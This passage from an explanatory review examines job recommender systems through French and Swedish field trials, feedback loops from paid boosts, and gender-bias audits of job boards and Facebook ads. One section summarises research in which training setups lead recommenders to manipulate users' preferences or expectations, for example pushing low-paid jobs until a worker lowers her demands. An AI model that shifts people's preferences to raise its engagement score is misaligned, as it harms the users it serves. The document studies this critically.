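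The 2022 trial compared U-rec, Vadore.0 and three mixtures of the two. The half-and-half mixture, for example, kept the half of the candidate vacancies that offered the best chance of being hired and sorted them by stated preference.

U-rec came last on ratings, clicks and applications, even though it most closely matched what workers had said they wanted. Its jobs received an average rating of 4.2 out of 10. Jobs from the half-and-half mixture were rated 0.24 points higher on average and got about 15% more clicks. Applications were too rare to show a clear difference between the lists, and the trial led to only three hires.

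The paper presents the mixture's result as evidence that neither system is enough alone. The mixture clearly beat U-rec, but its lead over Vadore.0 in clicks was less than 0.2 percentage points, which is smaller than the standard error on either estimate and could easily be chance. Better evidence for that claim comes from the same trial, in which some participants saw star ratings for how well the first two jobs matched their preferences and how likely an application was to succeed. Among participants with U-rec lists, those who saw the stars rated the jobs 0.28 points lower, perhaps because they learned how slim their chances were.

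For the 2023 trial the researchers added four recommenders:

- Application predicts which jobs a worker will apply for.
- Vadore.2 predicts hires, as Vadore.0 does, but also takes in the marks for stated preferences and the predictions about applications.
- The new mixture combines Vadore.2 with U-rec.
- XGBoost predicts hires with decision trees instead of a neural network, which helps to separate the effect of the training target from the effect of the modelling method.

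The trial also included France Travail's live matching tool. The tool has strict exclusions and found no vacancies for 15% of participants and fewer than ten for 49%, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

The table shows each recommender's results relative to U-rec and an estimate (explained below) of how close its lists came to the best possible welfare score.

| Recommender | Extra clicks per 100 recommendations | Extra applications per 100 | Extra hires per 10,000 | Share of best welfare score |
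|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-rec | – | – | – | 24% |
| XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 61% |
| Vadore.0 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 63% |
| New mixture | 1.14 | 0.22 | 1.06 | 73% |
| Application | 1.28 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 83% |
| Vadore.2 | 1.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 91% |

The Application and Vadore.2 recommenders roughly doubled the rate at which people applied. XGBoost also led to more applications than Vadore.0, although both were trained on hires. The modelling method may therefore account for part of the improvement that seems to come from a better training target.

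The column for hires deserves little weight. U-rec's rate was 0.42 hires per 10,000 recommendations, or about one hire if the trial's fifteen groups were equal in size. The reported rates imply roughly thirty hires across all six recommenders. Vadore.2's lists, which scored best on welfare, led to no more hires per recommendation than U-rec's. Such small numbers are no evidence against Vadore.2, but they don't support it either, so the case for it rests on the model and on what people clicked and applied for.

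It is also unclear when the researchers chose their outcomes. The paper describes ratings, clicks, applications and hires in the 2023 trial as preregistered. The public registry entry, Bied (2025), in *Designing Job Recommendation Algorithms for Job Seekers*, has a citation date of September 2025, more than two years after the emails went out. If that was the first registration, it offers less protection than usual against choosing outcomes after seeing the results. However, the four outcomes are obvious choices, and the 2022 trial had already used ratings, clicks and applications.

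### How much the training target mattered

To estimate welfare, the researchers used the 2023 data to predict two things about every recommended vacancy: the chance that the worker would apply and the chance that an application would succeed. They combined these predictions into a welfare score, scored every vacancy open at the time, and used the ten highest-scoring vacancies for each worker as a benchmark list. To avoid overstating the results, they fitted the prediction models on half of the participants, evaluated the lists on the other half, and repeated this with 500 different splits.

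By this measure, the worst choice of target was U-rec's, which was based on workers' own stated wishes. An average U-rec vacancy was worth about a quarter as much to the worker as an average vacancy on the benchmark list. An application to a U-rec job had an estimated 0.4% chance of leading to a hire, compared with 1.9% for a Vadore.2 job. A public body with no commercial motive could therefore serve its users badly just by choosing a target that sounds reasonable.

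The inversion problem was much smaller. Application, which only tries to predict behaviour, reached 83% of the benchmark. Replacing its lists with the best possible ones would raise the welfare score by about a fifth, whereas replacing U-rec's lists would more than quadruple it. The researchers call the gap between behaviour-based and welfare-based rankings positive but "quantitatively modest".

That finding suggests that a recommender can learn from behaviour without serving workers badly. LinkedIn's free pipeline also aims at expected applications, and the French result is mildly reassuring about that target, though not about the auction or the blending model. The researchers caution that rankings based on applications did reasonably well in a setting where people rarely applied for anything, and that the gap could be much larger on a site where recommendations strongly affect what people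 apply for.

The results also call for caution because the benchmark is built from the recommenders' own scores. Vadore.2's score was the only one that significantly predicted whether an application succeeded, and Application's was the strongest predictor of whether people applied. Those two systems were therefore likely to come close to the benchmark, and Vadore.2's 91% means that it came close to the best list anyone could build from these scores. All six might prove far from ideal when compared with a recommender that had better information about workers. The estimates of hiring chances are also uncertain because they rest on the same thirty or so hires.

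### What the welfare score takes for granted

The welfare score is based on the assumption that a worker's applications reliably show what she would gain. In the model, she knows her own tastes and chances and never applies by mistake. Suppose the care assistant keeps applying for night work because she wrongly believes that no day employer would take her. Her application chance for night jobs rises, and so does their welfare score. The trials can't detect this kind of error because the benchmark is based on the same behaviour as the recommenders. The modest gap was calculated on the assumption that workers choose well.

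The researchers tested part of the model. They used the random assignment of recommenders to estimate what makes people apply, based on 499,200 recommendations from both trials. A better match with stated preferences and a higher hiring chance each made an application more likely, as the model predicts. But they had to infer utility from search criteria, which leave out much of what people care about in a job. The paper also has no data on whether anyone who found work liked the job or stayed in it.

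Workers in the main model are also myopic, meaning they don't become choosier when a better recommender improves their prospects. In an appendix, the researchers relax this assumption. Recommendations that help a myopic worker still help a forward-looking one, but by less, because she turns down jobs she would otherwise have tried for. The welfare score then no longer gives exactly the best ranking, which becomes much harder to find because the ideal recommender depends on her standards, which themselves depend on the recommender.

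### Whether recommendations help workers at all

Testing whether recommendations help requires a comparison group that doesn't get them. The strongest evidence comes from Platsbanken, Sweden's largest online job board, which the Swedish public employment service runs free for employers and job seekers. In *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) describe a year-long trial on the site with 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. A random half of the users saw a personal list of suggested jobs, and only a random half of the vacancies could appear on it.

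The Swedish recommender learned only from clicks. It found people who had viewed the same ads as a user and suggested other jobs those people had viewed. Data protection rules kept it from using employment records or personal characteristics. If learning from behaviour were badly harmful, the harm should have appeared in a system trained only on clicks.

The recommendations helped a little. Users clicked 44% more on recommended jobs and slightly less on others, so their total clicks rose by only 0.4%. Among users who had been on the unemployment register, the share with any earnings after the recommendations began rose by 0.4 percentage points from 60.5%. That is a relative increase of 0.7%, or about one extra person in work for every 250 who saw suggestions. Average earnings also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. In an undated seminar abstract, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik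 and Rathelot give a similar estimate, a 0.6% increase in employment.

The Swedish results also suggest how a system not based on economic theory could be useful. The jobs it recommended were less popular and had been posted longer than the jobs people found themselves, so workers may have missed them in ordinary search results. Recommendations had larger effects when the vacancy was less popular and when it was further from the worker's usual area or occupation. The effects were about twice as large for people who were young, unemployed or less educated.

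Le Barbanchon and colleagues found no significant increase in hiring or growth at firms with more recommended vacancies. They point out that each vacancy received only 2% more applications, which may be too small a change to show up in a firm's monthly hiring. Some of the jobs may also have gone to other people without the recommendations.

France Travail has also tested recommendations against an untreated group, but it recommended firms instead of vacancies. Its website La Bonne Boîte predicts which firms are likely to hire, whether or not they have advertised, and encourages people to send them unsolicited applications. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 800,297 job seekers in late 2019. About 533,000, chosen at random, received emails naming particular firms, and the rest received nothing.

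The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by 1%, or about one extra job for every 700 people. This effect was only marginally significant, and the emails did not clearly change people's overall chance of finding a job. Naming a firm in an email raised the worker's chance of getting a job there by 18%, but from a very low base.

The main obstacle was that few people acted on the advice. Recipients applied to about 7% of the firms in their emails, only around one percentage point more than they would have without the advice. The applications were fairly effective. Behaghel and colleagues estimate that one in every 143 succeeded, 2.7 times the rate for an average firm on the site.

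The trial also casts doubt on the assumption, built into the welfare score, that workers know their chances. Applications to firms with above-median hiring forecasts were 3.4 times as likely to succeed as applications to other firms, but without the emails, job seekers would have applied to those firms only slightly more often. If people know so little about their chances, their applications are a poorer guide to their interests than the score's design implies, and a recommender that adds information about hiring can help them more than one that copies their past behavior.

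In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues tested a French website that gave job seekers search tips and suggested new occupations and places to look. People adopted some of the tips, but the site had no effect on employment. CASD's *ROLCONS* project is meant to measure whether France Travail's own recommendations lead to lasting work, with or without a counsellor's involvement.

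In the three large trials, recommendations had small effects on employment at best. None of the recommenders carried advertising, so the trials provide little evidence about what a commercial ranking does. Judging by the size of the effects, though, a platform that moved from a good list to a mediocre one might change employment by a fraction of a percentage point. That would matter across millions of users, but no individual worker could notice it.

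### When many workers get the same advice

The welfare score ignores competition from other job seekers. Suppose France Travail put the clinic's day job at the top of the page for every care assistant in town. So many might apply that the chance of being hired fell from 0.05 to 0.01. Even if the care assistant were just as willing to apply, the job's welfare score would drop from 0.0112 to 0.0022, below the scores of both the hospital and nursing home jobs. The French researchers deliberately left this effect, which economists call congestion, out of their model. They suggest that a later step could limit how often a vacancy appears across everyone's lists.

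To limit congestion, the Swedish team excluded from its recommendations any vacancy with more than 200 clicks in the past 30 days, which removed roughly the most popular 15%. It also randomised both which vacancies were recommended and which users saw recommendations, so it could measure the congestion that remained. Users who saw no recommendations were 1.5% less likely to get a job that the site was recommending to others than a similar job that it was not recommending to anyone.

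Congestion offset little of the benefit. For the recommended jobs, Le Barbanchon and colleagues calculate that extra applications alone would have raised users' employment by 3.1%. The extra applications succeeded less often than the ones people would have sent anyway, which reduced the gain by about one percentage point. Congestion reduced it by only 0.05 points, leaving a net gain of about 2%. A comparison with local markets where the site recommended nothing also showed no significant displacement.

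In the French trial, some firms appeared in about twice as many emails as others, and applications to those firms seem to have succeeded less often, though the estimate is imprecise. Behaghel and colleagues also cite a Danish trial in which advice about vacancies helped the people who received it, but displaced others considerably when most job seekers in a local market took part. Small trials can miss this effect because a recommender may help each user much less when all workers use it than when only one in ten does.

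For that reason, the French team chose recommendations to maximise the expected number of jobs across a whole commuting area, rather than sending each person the firms where she had the best chance. Its model assumed that each further application to a firm adds less to that firm's hiring. Some workers would therefore get a firm that was second best for them so that others had a better chance elsewhere. This conflict is between workers, not with an employer or platform. Anyone who compared such a worker's list with the best list for her alone would find a gap, and would need to know about the other applicants to tell that the gap wasn't drift.

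## How a recommender's own choices distort what it learns about a worker

Each job seeker in the French trials received a single list, so the trials couldn't show how a feedback loop develops from one list to the next. If a recommender doesn't account for its own earlier choices, an employer's payment can determine the direction of the recommender's errors about a worker.

### A loop with two kinds of job

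Suppose the care assistant always clicks on 10% of the day jobs she sees and 5% of the night jobs, so by this measure she likes day work twice as much. The site shows her 1,000 listings in each round, starting with 500 of each kind. It then divides the next 1,000 in proportion to her clicks, after multiplying the night clicks by a boost, *k*. Night jobs get this boost because their employers pay for promotion, much as employers do in LinkedIn's auction.

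If the site shows *x* night jobs for every day job, she makes *x*/2 night clicks for every day click. In the next round the site therefore shows

*k* × *x*/2

night jobs for every day job. Each round multiplies the ratio by *k*/2, so night jobs lose ground if the boost is below 2 and gain ground if it is above 2.

| Round | Night jobs' share of the list, boost of 1.5 | Night jobs' share, boost of 3 | Clicks on day jobs, boost of 3 | Clicks on night jobs, boost of 3 |
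|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 43% | 60% | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 36% | 69% | 31 | 35 |
| 6 | 19% | 88% | 12 | 44 |
| 11 | 5% | 98% | 2 | 49 |

Night jobs gradually disappear from the list with a boost of 1.5, despite the payment, but come to dominate it with a boost of 3. At the higher boost, the care assistant clicks on more night jobs than day jobs from the third round on, and anybody who looked only at the click totals would conclude that she prefers nights.

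In the model, the payment's effects also last after it stops. Suppose employers pay for the boost of 3 for five rounds and then stop. The site now shows 7.6 night jobs for every day job, and the ratio halves each round from here. It takes about eight more rounds to fall to one night job for every 32 day jobs, the ratio it would have reached by round five if nobody had paid. Even that list is distorted, because she likes night work half as much as day work and the loop has almost removed it.

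The model is cruder than many real systems because it uses raw click counts. LinkedIn's model of applications also learns from jobs that members skipped, so its training data contain some information about which jobs members saw.

### Correcting for what the site showed

The simplest correction is to divide the clicks on each kind of job by the number of times the site showed it. In round six, 12 clicks on 116 day jobs and 44 clicks on 884 night jobs give rates of about 10% and 5%, which match her true rates. If the site used these rates instead of raw clicks, the paid boost of 3 would still favor night jobs, but their share of the list would stay at 60% in every later round instead of growing.

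*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a model of choice that works the same way. The chance that a user picks an item is proportional to the item's frequency in the list times a term that rises with the user's preference for it. Dividing this chance by the item's frequency leaves the preference term.

The correction depends on an accurate count of the listings she saw. If the site counts a listing at the bottom of the page as shown when she never scrolled that far, it will underestimate her interest in it. The correction also needs enough listings. By round eleven, only 17 of the 1,000 are day jobs, and there is a one-in-six chance that she clicks on none of them, in which case the site would put her interest in day work at zero. If the site stops showing day jobs altogether, it can't estimate her interest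 in them from her clicks, so it has to show her some anyway or ask her.

An experiment on a short-video platform suggests that this blind spot is real. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a week-long campaign in which the platform raised the ranking of videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among users who got the campaign, and their use of the platform stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and that the boost supplied the missing data, which led the system to show them more of that content.

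A paid boost could help a worker in the same way if it showed her a kind of job she would like but never sees. But the campaign also shows the inversion problem. It was supposed to get people off the app, and a better estimate of what they would watch kept them on it.

When a worker and a job don't match, the worker may never have seen the job, may not have wanted it, may have failed the employer's screening or may have dropped out for some other reason. *De-conflating Preference and Qualification* (Kan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts preference and qualification separately, and it did far better at both than a language model prompted with a few examples. However, the test used synthetic candidates and jobs with separate labels for preference and qualification, which real records rarely have.

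The effort of applying also affects whether workers apply. In *Why Don't Jobseekers Search More?*, Field, Garlick and colleagues (2023) changed the default way of starting an application on a job platform in Pakistan, and applications rose by 600%. A new procedure doesn't change people's taste in jobs that much. If night jobs had a shorter application form than day jobs, even a recommender with a complete record of what the care assistant had seen would overestimate her liking for nights.

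### When the worker changes too

So far, the care assistant's wishes have stayed the same and only the site's estimate of them has gone wrong. Now suppose that after months of seeing mostly night jobs, she starts clicking on 10% of them instead of 5%. The corrected data will correctly show the increase. If the recommender caused this change in her wishes, researchers call it an induced preference shift.

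The worker may have come to like night work, or she may want day shifts as much as ever and have concluded that none are available. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, the threshold for applying depends partly on what a worker can expect if she keeps looking. A page of poor jobs could lower that expectation, and with it the lowest wage she would accept, without changing her tastes.

We can't tell these explanations apart from clicks alone. Somebody would have to ask her which shifts she wants, how likely she thinks she is to get them and what pay she would accept. Showing that the recommender was responsible also requires comparing her with similar workers who, by chance, saw different lists. The distinction matters because better statistics can correct a wrong estimate, but if she has lowered her wage demand, she will also ask for less on the next site and in her next pay negotiation.

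### How training can favour changing people

Much of the theory comes from AI research on news and entertainment. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) observed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its user base easier to predict, either by changing users or by driving some of them away. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data.

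To find out which training methods exploit this, the researchers trained programs to predict pairs of random numbers that averaged zero. Zero was always the best guess for the current step, but a guess above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs trained this way often guessed above 0.5, which made their current prediction worse but the next one easier.

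A toy news recommender showed a similar pattern. Putting an article at the top of the list always raised users' interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Adding the outer training loop made predictions accurate sooner, but it also moved users' interests faster and further. The researchers had built the effect on users into the simulation, so the result shows only that a training method can enlarge it. They tried to prevent this by rotating programs among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

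The finding is relevant to job boards because a platform may run an outer loop without calling it one, by trying several ranking models on its members and keeping the one that brings in the most applications. This process may select a model that changes what members will settle for, even though each model was trained only to predict the next click.

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed forecasting such shifts before a new recommender goes live. A model learns from past lists and choices how users' preferences tend to move, then simulates how they would move under the new system. The researchers compare the result with two kinds of change they treat as safe. One is no change, and the other is the change that would occur if users saw random items, which is meant to approximate having no recommender.

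They tested this on simulated users. The table shows how much value users got from the items they chose, as judged by their preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had after seeing random items.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
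| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create and worst when judged by the other two sets of preferences. The penalty largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which few commercial platforms would consider small.

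The researchers also set up the simulation so that a long-term system would gain from influencing people, and real users may be harder to influence. A random list of vacancies is not obviously neutral either. In a town where most vacancies are for night work, most of the list would be night jobs.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a simple class of cases, that influencing people becomes more worthwhile for a system as it plans further ahead. Suppose a recommender can get three applications a week from a worker without changing her expectations. If it instead shows her only low-paid jobs, she sends one a week for four weeks, then lowers her expectations and sends five a week. Both approaches yield 24 applications over eight weeks, and the second yields more over any longer period. A system that looks only one week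 ahead would never choose the second approach, but it would also ignore delayed harms, such as the loss of trust that follows clickbait.

Tests since then have not established how often this happens to people. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users based on language models saw only action and horror films, and after about 20 pages they began to rate those genres higher. The experiment checked whether the simulator could reproduce a known human tendency, so it adds little evidence about humans. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the general difficulty that live experiments are realistic but short and subject to the platform's policies, while simulations can run for any length of time but depend on their assumptions.

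### What trials with job seekers have found

The most direct evidence comes from a trial with 52,465 people registered with France Travail. In October 2023, Crépon, Frot and Gaillac used a survey and official records to predict who was too optimistic or too pessimistic about finding work (*Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, 2026). At the end of the survey, randomly selected participants could see a message suggesting four occupations close to the one they wanted.

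Among optimists who already applied for jobs on the site, the suggestions raised applications to advertised vacancies by 11% over two months, and applications in the suggested occupations by 21%. The increase came mostly from optimists who already thought they had reasonable chances outside their main occupation. Pessimists did not apply to more vacancies, but they approached more firms directly. A month later, neither group had clearly changed its view of its chances in different occupations.

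So the suggestions seem to have prompted people to act on opinions they already held. A recommender trained on this group's applications would record a new interest in the suggested occupations, even though the survey found little change in what people believed.

Some of the pessimists received a different message, in which they read that half of job seekers spend at least ten hours a week searching and that they themselves could aim for better-paid jobs. Those with low wage demands also saw a target wage. On average, this message raised the lowest monthly wage that people would accept by 1.9%, or about €39, compared with the control group. The list of occupations had no significant effect on that wage.

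Crépon and colleagues conclude that the message raised people's aspirations without changing their beliefs about the market, and that it did so only for those who saw the target wage. The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the increase was 2.4% for people who saw the target wage and 1.6% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Fewer than a quarter of participants gave usable answers to the follow-up survey, although correcting for who responded made little difference to the results.

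The message told people they could apply for jobs at the target wage, but that target was the median of what similar job seekers had said they would accept, not a market wage. A site might lower wage demands in the same way by showing a figure chosen to suit employers, though nobody in this trial saw such a figure.

Information about pay can lower wage demands as well as raise them. In *Wage Expectations and Job Search*, Altmann, Mahlstedt and colleagues (2026) surveyed 9,000 Danish job seekers and told a random half what comparable workers earned when they found new jobs. People who had expected too much lowered the wage they would accept, and people who had expected too little raised it. Both groups became more likely to find work.

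Workers also respond to information about what employers want. In *(Mis)Perceptions of the Labor Market*, Deschamps, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) found that freelancers on a large European platform underestimated how much a higher asking price deters recruiters and overestimated the value of prestigious credentials. After freelancers received personalised feedback, the share who updated their profiles that day rose by three to five percentage points, several times the usual rate.

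All of this is thin evidence about recommenders. The changes in wage demands followed explicit statements about pay or effort, and a ranked list contains no such statements. Other trials of recommendations, such as *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience* by Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025), which had about 1,250 participants, focus on whether people find jobs. A Cornell trial registered as *Job search online* (2025) was designed to test how information about competition for jobs interacts with a recommender, but its registry entry lists no results. Testing the loop would require following workers through months of lists from a system that kept retraining on their responses, and none of these studies did that.

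### Changes the worker later endorses

Even good evidence that the care assistant's preferences had changed would not settle whether the change was bad for her. Suppose she takes a night job after a year in which her lists were full of them. Six months later she says she is glad, because the ward is quiet and she has her afternoons free. The job goes against her original preferences but suits her current ones, so whether the recommender served her well depends on which preferences we judge it by.

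The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues examines eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and finds a flaw in each. If a recommender were judged by the worker's initial preferences, the night job would count against it, but so would interesting her in a nursing course she had never considered. Following initial preferences can even make people miserable. In one of the paper's examples, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there.

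Judging a system by a worker's final preferences gives it credit for any change it can get her to accept, by any means. Adding up her satisfaction at each moment, which is roughly what systems trained on long-term engagement do, has a similar weakness, because enough contented years will outweigh any amount of pressure at the start. Counting only the immediate effect of each list does not solve the clickbait problem. Another rule treats one set of preferences as correct, but someone still has to choose which set.

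Two rules rely on how a job seeker's preferences would have developed without the system. One judges the system's job lists by those preferences, and the other forbids any influence on her preferences. Following either rule means giving up on helping her change for the better. It is also unclear what "without the system" means for a job seeker, since she would probably have used another job board.

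The last rule allows influence only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. A better-paid day job near home might pass, because she would have welcomed it before and after. The night job fails if her earlier self would rather have had no recommender. The rule is too cautious, and in several of the paper's examples only doing nothing satisfies it.

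Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula can settle the matter, because a different story with the same mathematics can make the same influence look welcome or sinister. The care assistant's approval of the night job, for example, would be more convincing if she had seen the clinic's day job and turned it down, or if she still approved after learning that the nursing home had paid for its place on her page.

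A lower wage demand can be easier to judge than a new taste for night work. If she asks for less because she underestimates what care assistants earn, the site can tell her so without deciding whether to follow her earlier or current preferences. If she had been asking for more than any local employer pays, the Danish results suggest that lowering her demand might help her find work.

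## Audits that tested whether job boards pass on employers' preferences

A job recommender can learn from workers and from recruiters, who choose which profiles to open, contact or reject. If some recruiters favour women and others favour men, a system that learns from their choices will show different jobs to equally qualified men and women. Researchers have used matched fictitious profiles to look for this on Chinese job boards. Others have studied who sees job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn.

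### How a recruiter's taste reaches a worker's list

Suppose a man joins the care assistant's job site with the same training, experience and preference for day shifts. Recruiters at clinics tend to open women's profiles, while recruiters for night work tend to open men's. The site ranks jobs by the chance that the worker applies multiplied by the chance that the recruiter responds.

| Worker and job | Chance the worker applies | Chance the recruiter responds | Score |
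|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, day job | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Woman, night job | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Man, day job | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Man, night job | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 |

Both would rather work days, but the site ranks the day job first for her and the night job first for him. Its predictions of what people will do are accurate. If responses lead to hires at the same rate everywhere, even the welfare score from the French trials ranks the night job first for him, because the clinics are less likely to hire him.

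It is hard to judge whether job sites should learn from recruiters' behaviour. Doing so saves a man the effort of applying to clinics that will probably turn him down, but those clinics then receive few applications from men and have little opportunity to change their minds.

The recommender can find existing members who resemble a new worker and recommend the jobs whose recruiters responded well to those members. It can also learn from years of past responses. Recruiters' opinions of other people may therefore affect which jobs a worker is shown before anyone has opened her profile.

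Some services recommend candidates to recruiters. On the Danish portal that Kaya and Bogers studied, companies pay for recruiting help, and a model scores CVs from a database of more than 160,000 against each vacancy. Recruiters see the highest-scoring CVs, draw up a shortlist and encourage those people to apply. Job seekers left off the shortlist may never hear of the job.

### Matched profiles on four Chinese job boards

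Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, audited China's four largest job boards, which are free for workers and charge employers to post jobs and search CVs. They created 2,240 fictitious profiles in pairs of one man and one woman. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, experience, city and target occupation, and differed only in declared gender and a matching name. The target occupations ranged from administrative assistant to sales director.

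The two profiles in a pair went live at the same time, and the researchers immediately saved the jobs the board recommended to each. Two weeks later they logged in again and noted how often recruiters had viewed each profile. They saved the top ten recommendations, applied to all ten, then refreshed the page and saved the new top ten. They repeated this procedure twice at two-week intervals. By April 2021 they had collected 177,320 recommendations.

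On average, 87.6% of the jobs on the man's or the woman's list also appeared on the other's, and 12.4% appeared on only one. This difference does not prove bias, since a board may spread applicants across vacancies to avoid crowding, or may process one profile slightly later than the other. Zhang and Kuhn therefore tested whether the jobs that only men saw differed systematically from those that only women saw.

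| Jobs recommended to men, compared with women | Among jobs that only one of the pair saw | Across the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| Posted pay | 1.5% higher | 0.2% higher |
| Experience required | 7.2% more | 0.9% more |
| Share at firms with 1,000 or more workers | 2.7 percentage points higher | 0.3 percentage points higher |
| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations less | 0.07 less |
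| Stereotypically male wording | 0.13 standard deviations more | 0.02 more |

The pay gap is small, partly because both profiles sought work in the same narrow occupation. This design would not detect whether the boards also steer women and men with less specific goals toward different occupations.

The differences in wording were much larger. The researchers took the 172 most common words and phrases in the ads and scored how stereotypically male or female each one was, using published word lists, two surveys and ChatGPT. Ads that only women saw more often mentioned patience, carefulness, facial features or figure. Ads that only men saw more often mentioned leadership, decision-making and work under pressure.

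The women's ads also mentioned regular hours, eight-hour days and flexible schedules more often, while the men's more often mentioned night work, overtime and long travel. None of the profiles stated a preference about hours, so the boards in effect inferred one from gender. Zhang and Kuhn point out that this helps women who want the hours that women typically want, but makes suitable jobs harder to find for anyone with less typical preferences. They suggest that boards ask workers for more detail about what they want.

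### Separating recruiters' actions from profile content

The researchers saved the first lists before the profiles had done anything and before any recruiter could react to them, so the boards could use only the profiles' content. In those lists, the gaps in experience, firm size and wording were already about as large as in the whole experiment. The pay gap was about three-quarters as large, though no longer statistically significant. Since only gender and name differed within a pair, the boards must have been using gender, which Chinese law permits.

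Zhang and Kuhn conclude that matching on profile content accounts for essentially all of the gaps, and that recruiters' reactions to the individual profile add relatively little. But employers' preferences could still influence much of the content matching, because the researchers include in it any model that a board had already trained on recruiters' responses to other workers. If recruiters had favoured women for assistant jobs for years, the first list of jobs recommended to a new woman could reflect that. The experiment isolates only the effect of what recruiters did after these profiles appeared.

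Over the next two weeks, recruiters could find and open the profiles, but the fictitious workers stayed inactive. The share of top-ten jobs that differed within a pair rose from 9.7% to 12.2%, the sharpest increase of the experiment. Pairs that recruiters viewed more often also diverged more, with about one more differing job per 100 for every ten extra views. Zhang and Kuhn's checks suggest that this association isn't entirely due to occupations with many vacancies, which might attract more views and produce more varied lists anyway.

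The boards therefore probably learned from recruiters' behaviour. It is less certain that they learned a preference for one gender, because even identical profiles would diverge if different recruiters happened to open them. The evidence on this comes from the ads' wording. Over the same two weeks, the gap in stereotypically female wording grew from just over 0.04 standard deviations to about 0.07, although this increase could be chance (p = 0.105). The gap was also larger for pairs with more views, and views of the woman's profile accounted for all of that association. The other gaps did not grow.

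After the profiles began applying for the jobs the boards recommended, the wording gap rose further, to more than 0.10, but it is unclear how much of this increase came from the applications. The increase is consistent with a feedback loop, since the boards could have treated each application as a sign that the worker liked their recommendations. However, recruiters were still viewing the profiles, which could also have affected the gap. When the researchers compared lists saved seconds before and after the applications, no gap had grown significantly.

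The fictitious workers also accepted every top-ten recommendation, while a real worker could ignore the ones that didn't suit her, though some site features make that less likely. After a worker applies for a job, all four boards suggest similar ones, and three offer a button that applies for all seven to fifteen of them at once. A recommender trained on these applications as if the worker had chosen each job would mostly be learning from its own suggestions.

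Employers on some Chinese boards can also express a preference more directly, because whoever creates an ad can specify a target gender that is visible to the recruiters handling it. This remains legal even though China has effectively banned gender requests in published ads. Recruiters told Zhang and Kuhn informally that they rarely use the feature.

### Job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn

Earlier audits looked at paid job ads on social networks. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues examined how Facebook distributes ads. They wrote job ads for different professions, ran them in a campaign that optimised for clicks and broke down the results by gender and race, according to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field. They concluded that Facebook's own delivery choices could produce biased outcomes.

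The advertiser in such a test is a researcher with no preference for men or women, so the bias comes from the platform's attempt to show each ad to the people most likely to click, not from an employer. This may hurt both employers and job seekers. For example, women who would have applied to a garage that is short of mechanics never hear of the job, and the garage loses those applicants.

A platform could reply that more men than women are qualified to repair cars. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana et al., 2021) was the first study to account for differences in qualifications systematically. It compared ads for jobs that need similar qualifications but tend to attract different genders. Zhang and Kuhn give the example of selling cars and selling jewellery, which both require sales skills. If Facebook distributed the two ads by qualifications alone, women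 should make up the same share of both audiences. If the jewellery ad reaches a higher share of women, something other than qualifications must affect who sees the ads.

Imana and colleagues found a gender skew on Facebook that differences in qualifications could not justify, but found no such skew on LinkedIn. Their comparison depends on pairing jobs that require the same qualifications, and selling cars may require knowledge that selling jewellery doesn't. Zhang and Kuhn's design avoids this problem because each pair of profiles has identical qualifications. The LinkedIn result also concerns ad delivery, so it is weak evidence about the ranking on LinkedIn's job pages.

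### The Dutch and French decisions on Meta

Global Witness, a British campaign group, ran similar tests by buying Facebook ads for real jobs it had found on Indeed. It used neutral words and pictures and didn't ask Facebook to target either gender. CNN reported tests in six countries, including the Netherlands and France. In a complaint to British regulators, Global Witness said that men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots, while women made up 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses.

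Unlike Imana and colleagues, Global Witness did not adjust these figures for who was qualified. This matters for the pilot figure because women are a small minority of pilots, so an audience that is one-quarter women may be less skewed than the profession.

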